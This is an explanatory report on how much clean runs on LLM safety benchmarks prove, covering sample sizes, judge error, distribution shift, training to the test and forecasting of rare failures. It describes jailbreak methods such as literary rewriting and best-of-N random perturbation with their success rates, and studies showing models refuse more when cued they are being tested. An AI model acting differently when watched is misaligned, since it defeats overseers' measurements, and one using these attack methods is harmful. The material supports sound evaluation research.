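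That correction is small, but false alarms can distort the result far more. The same judge would flag 29.7% of a perfect model's answers and 30.2% of those from a model with a harm rate of 1%. Telling the two apart reliably would take roughly 46,000 answers, even if the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly. Testers have to estimate those rates from a smaller set of human-labelled answers, and Feng and colleagues show how to allow for the added uncertainty. The best remedy is probably to have people check every flagged answer, which removes most false alarms but doesn't catch the harmful answers that the judge missed.

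### How far a clean run should move a reader

The rule of three takes no view on how safe the model is likely to be. Kaur asks how strongly a clean run should shift a reader from one view to another. The comparison is between an elevated harm rate, p_u, and an acceptable one, p_s, which Kaur sets at half of p_u because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is its probability at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

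$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

A reader multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by this ratio, so a ratio near zero is strong evidence of safety and a ratio of 1 is no evidence at all. Suppose a reader thinks the two rates are equally likely, then sees a clean run on 520 prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability of the elevated rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. When harm is that rare, models with either rate will often pass all 520 prompts, so a clean run is weak evidence of which rate a model has.

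Turning the formula round gives the number of prompts needed for a given strength of claim. These are Kaur's figures:

| What a clean run would establish | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
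| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row applies the rule of three in reverse, dividing 3 by 1% to get 300 prompts. The third row needs more prompts because the test must distinguish the elevated rate from a rate half as high.

The first column shows that benchmarks can be informative about common harms, and Kaur gives this as much weight as the rest. A few hundred prompts are enough to learn something substantial about a kind of harm that a badly trained model would commit once in every hundred requests. AdvBench has 520 prompts, enough for a tenfold shift in the odds. Seven of the eight test sets that Kaur examined have the 299 prompts needed for the second row. The exception is XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts measure over-refusal anyway. Kaur is partly arguing against the view that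 safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and for common harms the arithmetic refutes that view, provided that the prompts come from the right source.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains one harmful answer. On 520 prompts, the clean run is the stronger evidence when the elevated rate is above about 1 in 750. Below that rate, the run with one harmful answer is stronger, by a factor of about 26 at 1 in 10,000. Above about 1 in 375, a single harmful answer is itself evidence of safety, because a model at the elevated rate would usually have given more. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure that is evidence against safety only when the elevated rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

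### Harms too rare for any feasible test

Every entry in the last column of the table is above 100,000, which Kaur takes as the largest feasible number of independent trials. Call that ceiling N, and let τ be the likelihood ratio that the reader requires. The lowest elevated rate for which a clean run can be convincing is then about

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}$$

where r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the elevated one, here one half. Merely halving the odds is possible down to a rate of about 1 in 72,000. A tenfold shift is possible only down to about 1 in 22,000. For anything rarer, Kaur concludes, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

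The ceiling of 100,000 is a judgement about budgets, and someone with more money could raise it, but the main limit is the supply of prompts that are different enough to count separately. Participants in one of Anthropic's bug bounties sent 569,000 queries, but they were building on their own earlier attempts, so the queries amounted to far fewer independent trials. Software can easily write a million prompts, but many of them will be variations on one another.

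How much evidence to require depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur sets τ equal to 1/(L × O), where L is the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay, and O is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds needs a test result that lowers those odds a hundredfold. As the last row of the table shows, that takes 915 prompts at a rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

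All of these results depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed. Published estimates for leading models are sparse, and Kaur calls the chosen values "defensible rather than authoritative". Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as chemical or biological weapons, falls below the limit. A developer with a clean run on 520 prompts does not know which column of the table applies, and one who knew the rate well enough to choose a column would have little need for the test. The run is strong evidence if the question is whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, but almost worthless if the question is whether it is 0.01% or 0.005%.

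Reading the column headings as rates to rule out, rather than as estimates, avoids this problem. Someone who could tolerate one harmful answer in 1,000 requests but not one in 100 can use the first column whatever the model's true rate is. The difficulty is then deciding what rate is tolerable, and one in 100 is plainly too high for help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

The choice of r also matters. When the harm rates being compared are 1% and 0.9%, a tenfold shift takes about 2,280 prompts instead of 458. The harm rate depends on the judge too. A stricter judge that counts borderline answers as failures produces a higher harm rate, which takes fewer prompts to rule out. A clean run under that judge also bounds the rate of serious failures, since they are among those it counts, but such a run is harder to get.

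### Why comparing two models takes more prompts

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the old one, which takes many more prompts than bounding the harm rate of either. Kaur calculates that a clean run of 299 prompts is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%. Distinguishing a model with a 0.5% harm rate from one with a 1% rate takes about 3,679 prompts for each model.

In 520 prompts, the worse model would give 5.2 harmful answers on average and the better one 2.6. Chance alone moves the gap between them by about 2.8 in a typical run, so a real difference of 2.6 easily disappears. The probability that a test detects a real difference is its statistical power. By Kaur's simulations, AdvBench has a power of 22.6% in this comparison, and a 400-prompt version of HarmBench has 18.7%. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of prompts that each model needs is approximately

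$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. The gap between the rates appears squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of prompts.

Large differences in refusal rates take fewer prompts to detect than small ones. About 20 prompts per model would be enough to confirm a rise from 59% to 91.5%, like the one OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. Detecting the difference between Claude Fable 5 (96.94%) and Opus 4.8 (97.46%) on Anthropic's standard harmful requests would take about 16,000 prompts per model in a two-sided test.

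Kaur's figure of 3,679 applies when the two models answer separate sets of prompts. Developers usually give both models the same set, so comparing the answers prompt by prompt takes no extra work. Miller recommends this comparison because models tend to do badly on the same questions. In the best case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other also fails on, the requirement drops to about 1,230, which is still four times the number needed for a bound.

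A system card that compares several models on a dozen harms will show some differences by chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison made, including those a developer might prefer to leave out.

### When prompts resemble one another

Benchmark prompts often come in families, such as rewordings of one request or many requests put into one template, though we have so far counted each prompt as an independent sample. A model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others, so the tenth adds less information than the first. AdvBench, for example, has 24 requests for bomb-making instructions.

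Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical outcomes. The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of independent prompts that would be about equally informative. Even a weak correlation is expensive. For a clean run on 520 prompts:

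| Family size m | Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective prompts | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 520 | 0.57% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 274 | 1.1% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 153 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 52 | 5.6% |

The bounds in the lower three rows are rough. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between families.

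Miller measured the effect on tests of ability. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled its standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction added only 10%, so its size can't be guessed from a test's format. Many developers seem not to make this correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical pipelines for testing language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

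Testers estimate ρ by checking whether failures cluster in particular families, so they can't estimate it from a clean run, which has no failures. They have to take ρ from somewhere else, perhaps an earlier model that failed more often on the same prompts, or assume a high value to be safe.

### Counting prompts or counting answers

The same problem arises when a tester asks each question several times. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, published in July 2023 and discussed by Kaur, reported a test on 328 held-out prompts. Four responses were judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one observation, the rate is 4 out of 328, or 1.2%, with a two-sided 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The result is useful and more precise than most. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator of a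 harm rate.

But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual answers, so the share of harmful answers is more useful to a reader than the share of flagged prompts, but the card doesn't include it. If a prompt was flagged whenever at least one of its answers was harmful, the four prompts account for between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The harmful answers were evidently concentrated on a few prompts, and according to the card, about half of the sampled answers to one of the four were harmful.

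The choice of unit would have mattered even more if the run had been clean. Treating all 1,640 answers as independent would give an upper bound of 0.18%, while counting the 328 prompts would give 0.91%, five times as high. Repeating each prompt helps somewhat because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it adds no information about prompts the tester never tried. In an example of Miller's, with questions evenly spread in difficulty, asking each question five times cuts the variance of the score by 53%, while asking five times as many questions would cut it by 80%.

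*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) handles this choice well in a different setting, a check for false alarms in an automated evaluation system. It found none among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false alarm rate. Splitting the same data more finely gives none out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper calls that count descriptive and bases its conclusion on the 20 components.

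### What a developer may write

According to the same paper, the result shows only that the evaluator's false positive rate is below a limit for cases like those sampled, not that the evaluator has no false positives. Likewise, a clean safety test shows only that a model's rate of harmful answers is below a limit for prompts like those tested. A developer who reports that "the model produced no harmful answers" is describing the test accurately, but readers will take it as a claim about how the model behaves in general.

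To draw a conclusion about the model, the developer has to report the source of the prompts, how many independent prompts were used, how many answers were collected for each, the version tested and the judge. The prompts must also be a random sample from that source. AdvBench would not qualify, because a language model wrote its requests and many of them overlap. For a set of 520 prompts that did qualify, with one answer to each, the strongest claim the developer could justify is, "We sent this version of the model 520 prompts drawn independently from the source described above, and our judge found no harmful answers. With 95% confidence, it would find harmful answers to fewer than one in 174 further prompts from the same source."

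## Why does the result not carry over to users who choose their own prompts?

If a model gives no harmful answers on a fixed test set, a developer can put an upper limit on how often it will give them to further prompts from the same source. Prompts from users of the released model come from a different source. The limit applies to them only if the developer has a reason, beyond the test score, to think the model will respond to both kinds of prompts in the same way.

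### What has to link the test to real use

Let Q be the distribution of test prompts, as before, and let P be the distribution of prompts the model will receive in use. A clean run puts an upper bound on the average of the harm indicator h over Q. Kaur points out that it puts no bound on the average over P unless something links the two distributions. Suppose a model answers harmfully when the prompt is in a set A, and only then. If Q hardly ever samples A but P almost always does, the test will almost always come out clean, even though almost every answer in use will be harmful.

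One possible link is a limit on how much more common any prompt is in use than in the test. If P(x) ≤ cQ(x) for every prompt x, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[h(x)] = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) \le c\sum_x Q(x)\,h(x) = c\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[h(x)]$$

A clean run on 520 independent prompts bounds the average over Q at 0.57%. If c is 10, the bound for real use is 5.7%, which is still useful. If c is 175, the bound is over 100% and therefore uninformative. An attacker who sends only one prompt, which makes up a thousandth of Q, has a c of 1,000, and no finite c covers a prompt that the test could never have included. Assuming a limit on c may be reasonable for a large and varied public, but not for someone who repeatedly sends the same successful prompt.

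The link can also be an assumption about the model, namely that h(x) is roughly the same for every harmful prompt, in which case it doesn't matter who picks the prompts. Testers can check this assumption by rewording requests.

In September 2026, OpenAI added a similar warning about another kind of test to the alignment section of GPT-6 Astra's system card, noting that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

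### Two models with the same harm rate

Two hypothetical models each give harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts drawn from Q. The "scattered" model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each time it receives a prompt, whatever the prompt is. The "concentrated" model always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others.

| | Scattered model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate over Q | 0.1% | 0.1% |
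| Chance of a clean run, 520 prompts, one answer each | 59% | 59% |
| Chance of a clean run, 520 prompts, five answers each | 7% | 59% |
| Harm rate for an attacker who knows the worst prompt | 0.1% | 100% |

If the tester samples one answer per prompt, the number of failures has the same distribution for both models, so the score cannot distinguish them, however many prompts the tester draws. An attacker who tries random prompts from Q will need about a thousand attempts to find one that the concentrated model fails on, but that prompt will work every time, for anyone.

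Asking each question five times does separate the models, but it makes the more dangerous one look safer. The scattered model has 2,600 chances to fail and usually fails at least once, while the concentrated model repeats whatever it did the first time. If a tested model had to be one of these two, a clean run with five answers per prompt would favour its being the concentrated one by eight to one. Repetition is much more useful after a failure, because the tester can send the same prompt ten more times and see whether the model fails again.

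In the notation above, the scattered model's h is 0.001 everywhere, so its average over any P is 0.1%. The concentrated model's average can be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on P. Real models lie between these two. The prompts they receive can differ from those in the test because ordinary people ask for other things and attackers look for prompts the test left out. Developers can also widen the gap between test results and behavior in use by training on the tests.

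### Ordinary users

Kaur compared AdvBench and 400 HarmBench prompts with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The first measure of similarity used the words in each prompt, and the second used a small neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together. The benchmark prompts' similarity to one another was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the real messages was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

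A test of harmful requests should look different from ordinary traffic, since most people don't ask chatbots for bomb-making instructions. The comparison shows that a refusal rate on these lists can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will receive harmful answers. It doesn't show whether they will receive them more or less often than the refusal rate would imply. Harm can also arise in conversations without an explicit request for it, and OpenAI included such cases in its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

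Kaur also found that the two benchmarks are about as far from each other as either is from the real messages. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region of attack prompts. The distances fit that description rather poorly, but they do support the idea that a developer couldn't learn much about real use from agreement between AdvBench and HarmBench.

Kaur acknowledges that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. The benchmarks could resemble what attackers type, as their designers intended, even if they differ greatly from what most people type. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of none and thinks building one should come before enlarging the existing benchmarks.

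A developer can close much of the gap between test results and ordinary use by sampling users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes past conversations, has a new model write the next answer and counts the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tried this on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, it fixed its predictions before looking at any post-release data. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time.

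That is good evidence for a link between Q and P, at least when most of the people in P will behave next month much as they did last month. An attacker will adapt to the new model's refusals. Old conversations don't capture this, because their follow-up messages were written in response to an older model's answers. OpenAI describes the method as a complement to red teaming, not a replacement. Independent researchers can't easily repeat it because, as OpenAI acknowledges, laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with them.

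### Attackers who look for what the test left out

Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software decades ago. A program's reliability is the probability that it will run without failure for a given time. That probability depends on how people use the program, so engineers specify an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the inputs the program will receive. Each fault corresponds to a set of inputs that make the program fail. If test inputs follow the same profile as real ones, the failure rate in testing predicts the failure rate in use.

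In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether this approach could also measure security. They wanted to state the probability that a system would resist an attack of a given size, and found that much of reliability theory had a counterpart in security. A security breach corresponds to a failure, and a vulnerability to a fault. The operational profile was much harder to carry over. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, learn about the system as they go, and abandon approaches that stop looking promising. They sometimes invent attacks that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start. The probabilities of different inputs therefore shift during the attack, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that security will never have the fixed operational profile found in reliability.

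In their example, an attacker tries to guess one of 1,000 possible passwords and never repeats a guess. After 999 failures, a tester who treated the guesses as random samples would report a refusal rate of 100% and a tight upper bound on the risk, but the attacker would know the password. Even halfway through, the list of failed guesses would be valuable enough to sell, because the buyer would have only half as many passwords to try. Refusals from a language model are rarely this informative, but an attacker can still learn from them which wordings to drop.

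Littlewood and colleagues were less sure than this may suggest. They thought the distinction between an inventive attacker and the "perverseness of nature" was rather subtle, since the owner of a system sees unexpected inputs either way. They also thought that small efforts by many attackers, one after another, might look to the owner like a steady random process. An average rate could then describe casual misuse fairly, but it would still be a poor guide to attacks by a patient expert, or by a crowd of casual users who have all copied one expert's prompt. Littlewood and colleagues note that after a first breach, some vulnerabilities allow many more with little effort, as in the concentrated model above.

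Experiments are needed to show how uneven h is in real models. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from AILuminate, the MLCommons test, and had a language model rewrite them in five literary or scholarly styles, such as scholastic theology and stream-of-consciousness memoir. The rewriting was meant to keep the harmful goal and change only the presentation, but each rewritten request also included an interpretation exercise, so the change went somewhat beyond style. They sent each prompt as a single message to 31 models from the major developers, without follow-up or tailoring to any particular model. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and people reviewed the uncertain cases.

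The attack success rate, here the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer, was 3.84% for the original requests and 55.14% for the rewritten ones. Across rewriting styles, it ranged from 36.83% to 64.68%. MLCommons describes its plain test as covering a "naïve, non-adversarial user", and the low figure may be about right for such a user, but it understated the rate by a factor of about 14 for someone with access to an automatic rewriting tool.

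The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The judges were told to call an answer unsafe whenever they were unsure, which probably raised the rate more for the rewritten prompts, because indirect questions tend to get indirect answers that are harder to judge. All three judge models were also among the models tested. The highest rate, 68.99%, was for advice about elections, where a bad answer is less dangerous than one about weapons. But the judges can't have been flagging everything, because they found harmful answers to only 9.2% of the rewritten prompts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 81.0% from Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

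The differences between developers closely resemble the two-model example. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 gave harmful answers to about 1.6% of the original requests, and Anthropic's three models to about 2.7% (both calculated by subtraction from the published figures). A customer comparing refusal rates on these requests would have considered them equally safe or slightly preferred Kimi. On the rewritten requests, Kimi gave harmful answers 74.1% of the time and Anthropic's models 16.7%.

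Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no harmful answers to the rewritten requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So language models don't inevitably have this weakness, and training can evidently reduce it greatly. But one couldn't tell from the plain refusal rate which developers had done so.

### Training to the test

A test score also becomes a worse guide to real use when developers train a model to pass the test. Suppose attackers choose evenly among 1,000 ways of wording a request, the model fails to refuse each one 10% of the time, and the test covers 100 of them. If the developer trains the model until it always refuses those 100, and its behavior on the rest doesn't change, the test score rises from 90% to 100%, but the attackers' success rate falls only from 10% to 9%. Training usually generalizes somewhat, so the attackers' success rate would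 fall further, but the test score can't show how much further.

This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers are supposed to fix the failures they find, and lists like AdvBench have been online for years, where any model may have read them during training. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reports that recent models perform "close to perfectly" on its standard set of disallowed requests, and that the set is no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. A score near 100% could mean that the models have learned to recognize harmful intentions, or that they have learned what that sort of test question looks like.

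One way to investigate is to compare familiar prompts with new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers that screen requests for language models. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. For IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was 6.5 percentage points.

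Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the classifiers' training data, which could well be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Over half of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business, whereas many of the public ones were well-known jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. A classifier that had never seen any of them might still do worse on the new ones. Testing the classifiers on new prompts written in the same style as the public ones would separate the two explanations. A large drop in score on those would point to memorization. The cause hardly matters to a buyer, because the public score was misleading either way.

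A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes an experiment with four models in English and five Indian languages, in which some prompts included a cue that they were part of a safety evaluation. The cue raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13.8 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmless ones by only 3.9. A cue that avoided the words "test" and "evaluation" also raised refusals.

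It is not normally so obvious that a benchmark prompt is a test, so 13.8 points is not an estimate of how much any published score is inflated. Still, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models identified traditional tests as evaluations more often than they did real traffic. If a refusal depends partly on the model recognizing a test, even an attacker who copies a test prompt word for word may get a different answer from the one the tester got.

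### Would a larger or more varied test set solve the problem?

Better tests would prevent some of these failures, but making a test larger does very little on its own. Adding prompts from Q makes the estimate of the average over Q more precise but does not change P.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, put this in a formula. Their own subject is whether models decline to answer when a source document is flawed, but the mathematics is general. Let Δ be the largest gap that has opened between the average on the original test distribution and the average that the tester now wants to know. For an error tolerance ε larger than Δ, the probability that a fixed test of n prompts is off by more than ε is at most

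$$2\exp\left(-2n(\varepsilon-\Delta)^2\right)$$

With 10,000 prompts and a tolerance of two percentage points, the formula gives 0.07% if there is no gap and 27% if the gap is one point. Once the gap reaches two points, the formula guarantees nothing, however large n is. Testing on fresh prompts drawn from the current distribution restores the guarantee, but a tester can't draw from a distribution that attackers haven't yet settled on.

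A larger test set helps if the dangerous prompts are merely uncommon in Q, but some may be too rare for any feasible test to include. A 20-word request with five acceptable options for each word has about 95 trillion wordings, not counting changes in style or language.

Making a test's prompts more varied helps more than adding more of them. If AILuminate's plain test had included the five humanities styles, its scores would have been far lower and more informative. Generating new prompts for every round of testing also helps, because nobody can have trained a model on them. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used a language model to write new harmful requests based on a database of real AI incidents. Five models that scored at least 93% on an existing safety leaderboard gave safe responses to fewer than 70% of the new prompts. Gemini 3 fell from 93.1% to 55.5%. Other models held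 up well, and GPT-5 rose from 95.6% to 96.9%.

Deniz and colleagues selected difficult prompts on which models disagreed, so the lower scores don't estimate the failure rate for any actual group of users. On the leaderboard's seven refusal tests, the models' old and new rankings still agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would be the same order and 0 no relation). The overall leaderboard score had no such relation, because it also averaged in two tests that check answers for harmful language. A good fixed test may therefore show roughly which models are safer, even if its scores are badly wrong about how safe they are.

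Even a varied test set gives limited evidence about prompt styles nobody has tried. Each style counts as one observation, however many prompts the tester writes in it. If a model withstands five styles chosen at random, the 95% upper bound on the share of styles that would break it is 45%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 styles. Even then, the bound holds only if the tester sampled from all the styles attackers might ever use, including those not yet invented, and an attacker needs only one style that works. Attackers can also learn from a published test which approaches to skip. Keeping the test secret prevents this and makes it harder to train on the test, but attackers can still search for styles that work.

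Kaur concludes that testers, like attackers, should search for prompts that produce harm. A test is informative to the extent that it is more likely to produce harm from an unsafe model than from a safe one. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match that when the harm rates to be distinguished are 0.1% and 0.05%.

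These success rates are invented for illustration, and the advantage mostly disappears if the campaign breaks nearly every model. With success rates of 90% against unsafe models and 85% against safe ones, a failed campaign lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by only a third. To know which case applies, a developer has to run the same campaign against a model known to be unsafe and publish how often it succeeds. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models for comparison but almost never report that figure.

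## How fast does the chance of a failure grow with repeated attempts?

An attacker who gets a refusal can simply try again. Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of drawing a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent. As with a run of test prompts, the model gets through all k attempts safely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

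A model that gives no harmful answers on 520 test prompts could still give them at a rate of 0.57%. At that rate, someone who sends more prompts from the same source has a 5.6% chance of getting at least one harmful answer within 10 attempts, 44% within 100, 50% within about 120 and 99.7% within 1,000.

Since 0.57% is an upper bound, the true figures may be much lower. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of a failure after 1,000 attempts is only 1%. The same clean run is compatible with both 1% and 99.7%, so it is nearly useless as evidence about a patient attacker. A developer would need a clean run on about 58,000 independent prompts to show with 95% confidence that 1,000 attempts would succeed less than 5% of the time. Meeting the same standard for an attack of any other length also takes about 58 test prompts per attempt.

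### Why later attempts succeed less often

Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose the average harm rate is 1%. If every request has a rate of exactly 1%, then 100 attempts at each will get harmful answers to about 63% of them. If instead a tenth of the requests have a rate of 10% and the rest have zero, 100 attempts at each will get harmful answers to only about 10%, and further attempts will add almost nothing. Each refusal is evidence that the request is one of the hard ones, so the next attempt is less likely to work than the first.

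Attempts can also be duplicates. A model set to pick its most probable word every time will usually give the same answer to the same prompt, so 1,000 repetitions amount to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

### Ten thousand attempts per request

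Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how an attacker's success grows with the number of attempts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They took 159 requests from HarmBench and randomly changed the surface of the text, leaving each request readable. They sent up to 10,000 versions of each request and stopped at the first harmful answer. People then reviewed the answers that an automatic judge had flagged.

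Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text. The attack success rate, here the share of requests with at least one harmful answer, rose to 41% after 100 altered versions and 78% after 10,000. For GPT-4o, it reached 89% after 10,000. A hundred attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and produced harmful answers to half the requests. Developers have since replaced these models, and Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional safety filter on Google's, so the percentages don't show how current products would perform, but the way the success rate grows with repeated attempts is still informative.

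If all the requests had been equally hard, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply a harm rate of 0.53% per attempt. The simple formula would then predict 99.5% after 1,000 attempts and near certainty after 10,000, far above the actual 78%. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law instead. With S(N) as the attack success rate after N attempts,

$$-\log S(N) = aN^{-b}$$

A curve of this form fitted through the two Claude figures gives b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log S. It predicts a 75% success rate after 6,000 attempts, close to the measured 74%. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Their forecasts were too low for the models on which attacks eventually succeeded most often.

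Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain where the power law comes from. They reanalysed the same data and found that each request, taken alone, follows the simple formula. The average doesn't, because it mixes easy requests with very hard ones. If the requests' harm rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the share still unanswered after k attempts would be

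$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

After 99 attempts, 1% of the requests would still be refused, whereas almost none would be if every request had a one-half chance of producing a harmful response on each attempt. A power law appears when enough requests have a chance close to zero. Llama 3 8B had no such group of requests. It produced a harmful response to every request within the allowed attempts, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

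### How far the curve can be extended

Testing every model with 10,000 attempts per request takes a lot of computation, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. Estimating each request's harm rate separately from, say, 100 attempts and putting it into the simple formula works poorly for requests that produced no harmful response in those attempts. Their estimated rate is zero, so the formula predicts that they never will. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a smooth distribution of harm rates to all the requests together. When they used 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000, their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the separate estimates.

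*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the growth follows a fixed power law. In tests on small open-weight models, the exponent b rose steadily with the number of attempts, from 0.1 at the start to more than 2 after several hundred. Biroli fitted a different distribution of harm rates to the first 100 attempts and predicted the results at 10,000 better than the method of Feng, Liu and colleagues did. On one model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts but differed beyond that. The disagreement therefore matters far more for a forecast of a million attempts than for one of a few hundred.

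A more basic problem is that repetition gives the judge, as well as the model, more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 has a 63% chance of reporting a success within 1,000 attempts, even if the model never fails. When people checked a sample of the answers that Biroli's main judge had flagged, they considered only 14% of them harmful. For a second judge, the figure was 79%. The drifting exponent appeared with both judges, but the success rates themselves aren't reliable.

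The same caution applies to a result from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sampled 10,000 answers from small models to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without any jailbreak. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. A judge that mistook one harmless answer in 10,000 for a harmful one would produce a figure of 63% by itself. The judge was evidently more reliable than that on Olmo's answers, since Olmo's figure was much lower, but some of Llama's 74.0% could still be error.

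### Forecasting the worst prompt in a large deployment

A test may contain only a few hundred prompts, but a developer also wants to know how the model will respond to the billions it may receive after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

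Jones and colleagues measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. This is more informative than a single refusal, because most prompts that the model refuses once still have a small but nonzero probability. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls almost linearly with the score once the score is high enough. They fit a line to the ten highest scores, extend it to the share 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

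For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities (p) of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have at least 1%. Then −log p falls to two-thirds of its value, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the trend follows a straight line, −log p falls to two-thirds again with each further tenfold step in rarity. The forecast elicitation probability is then 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000, although the test may have produced no harmful answer.

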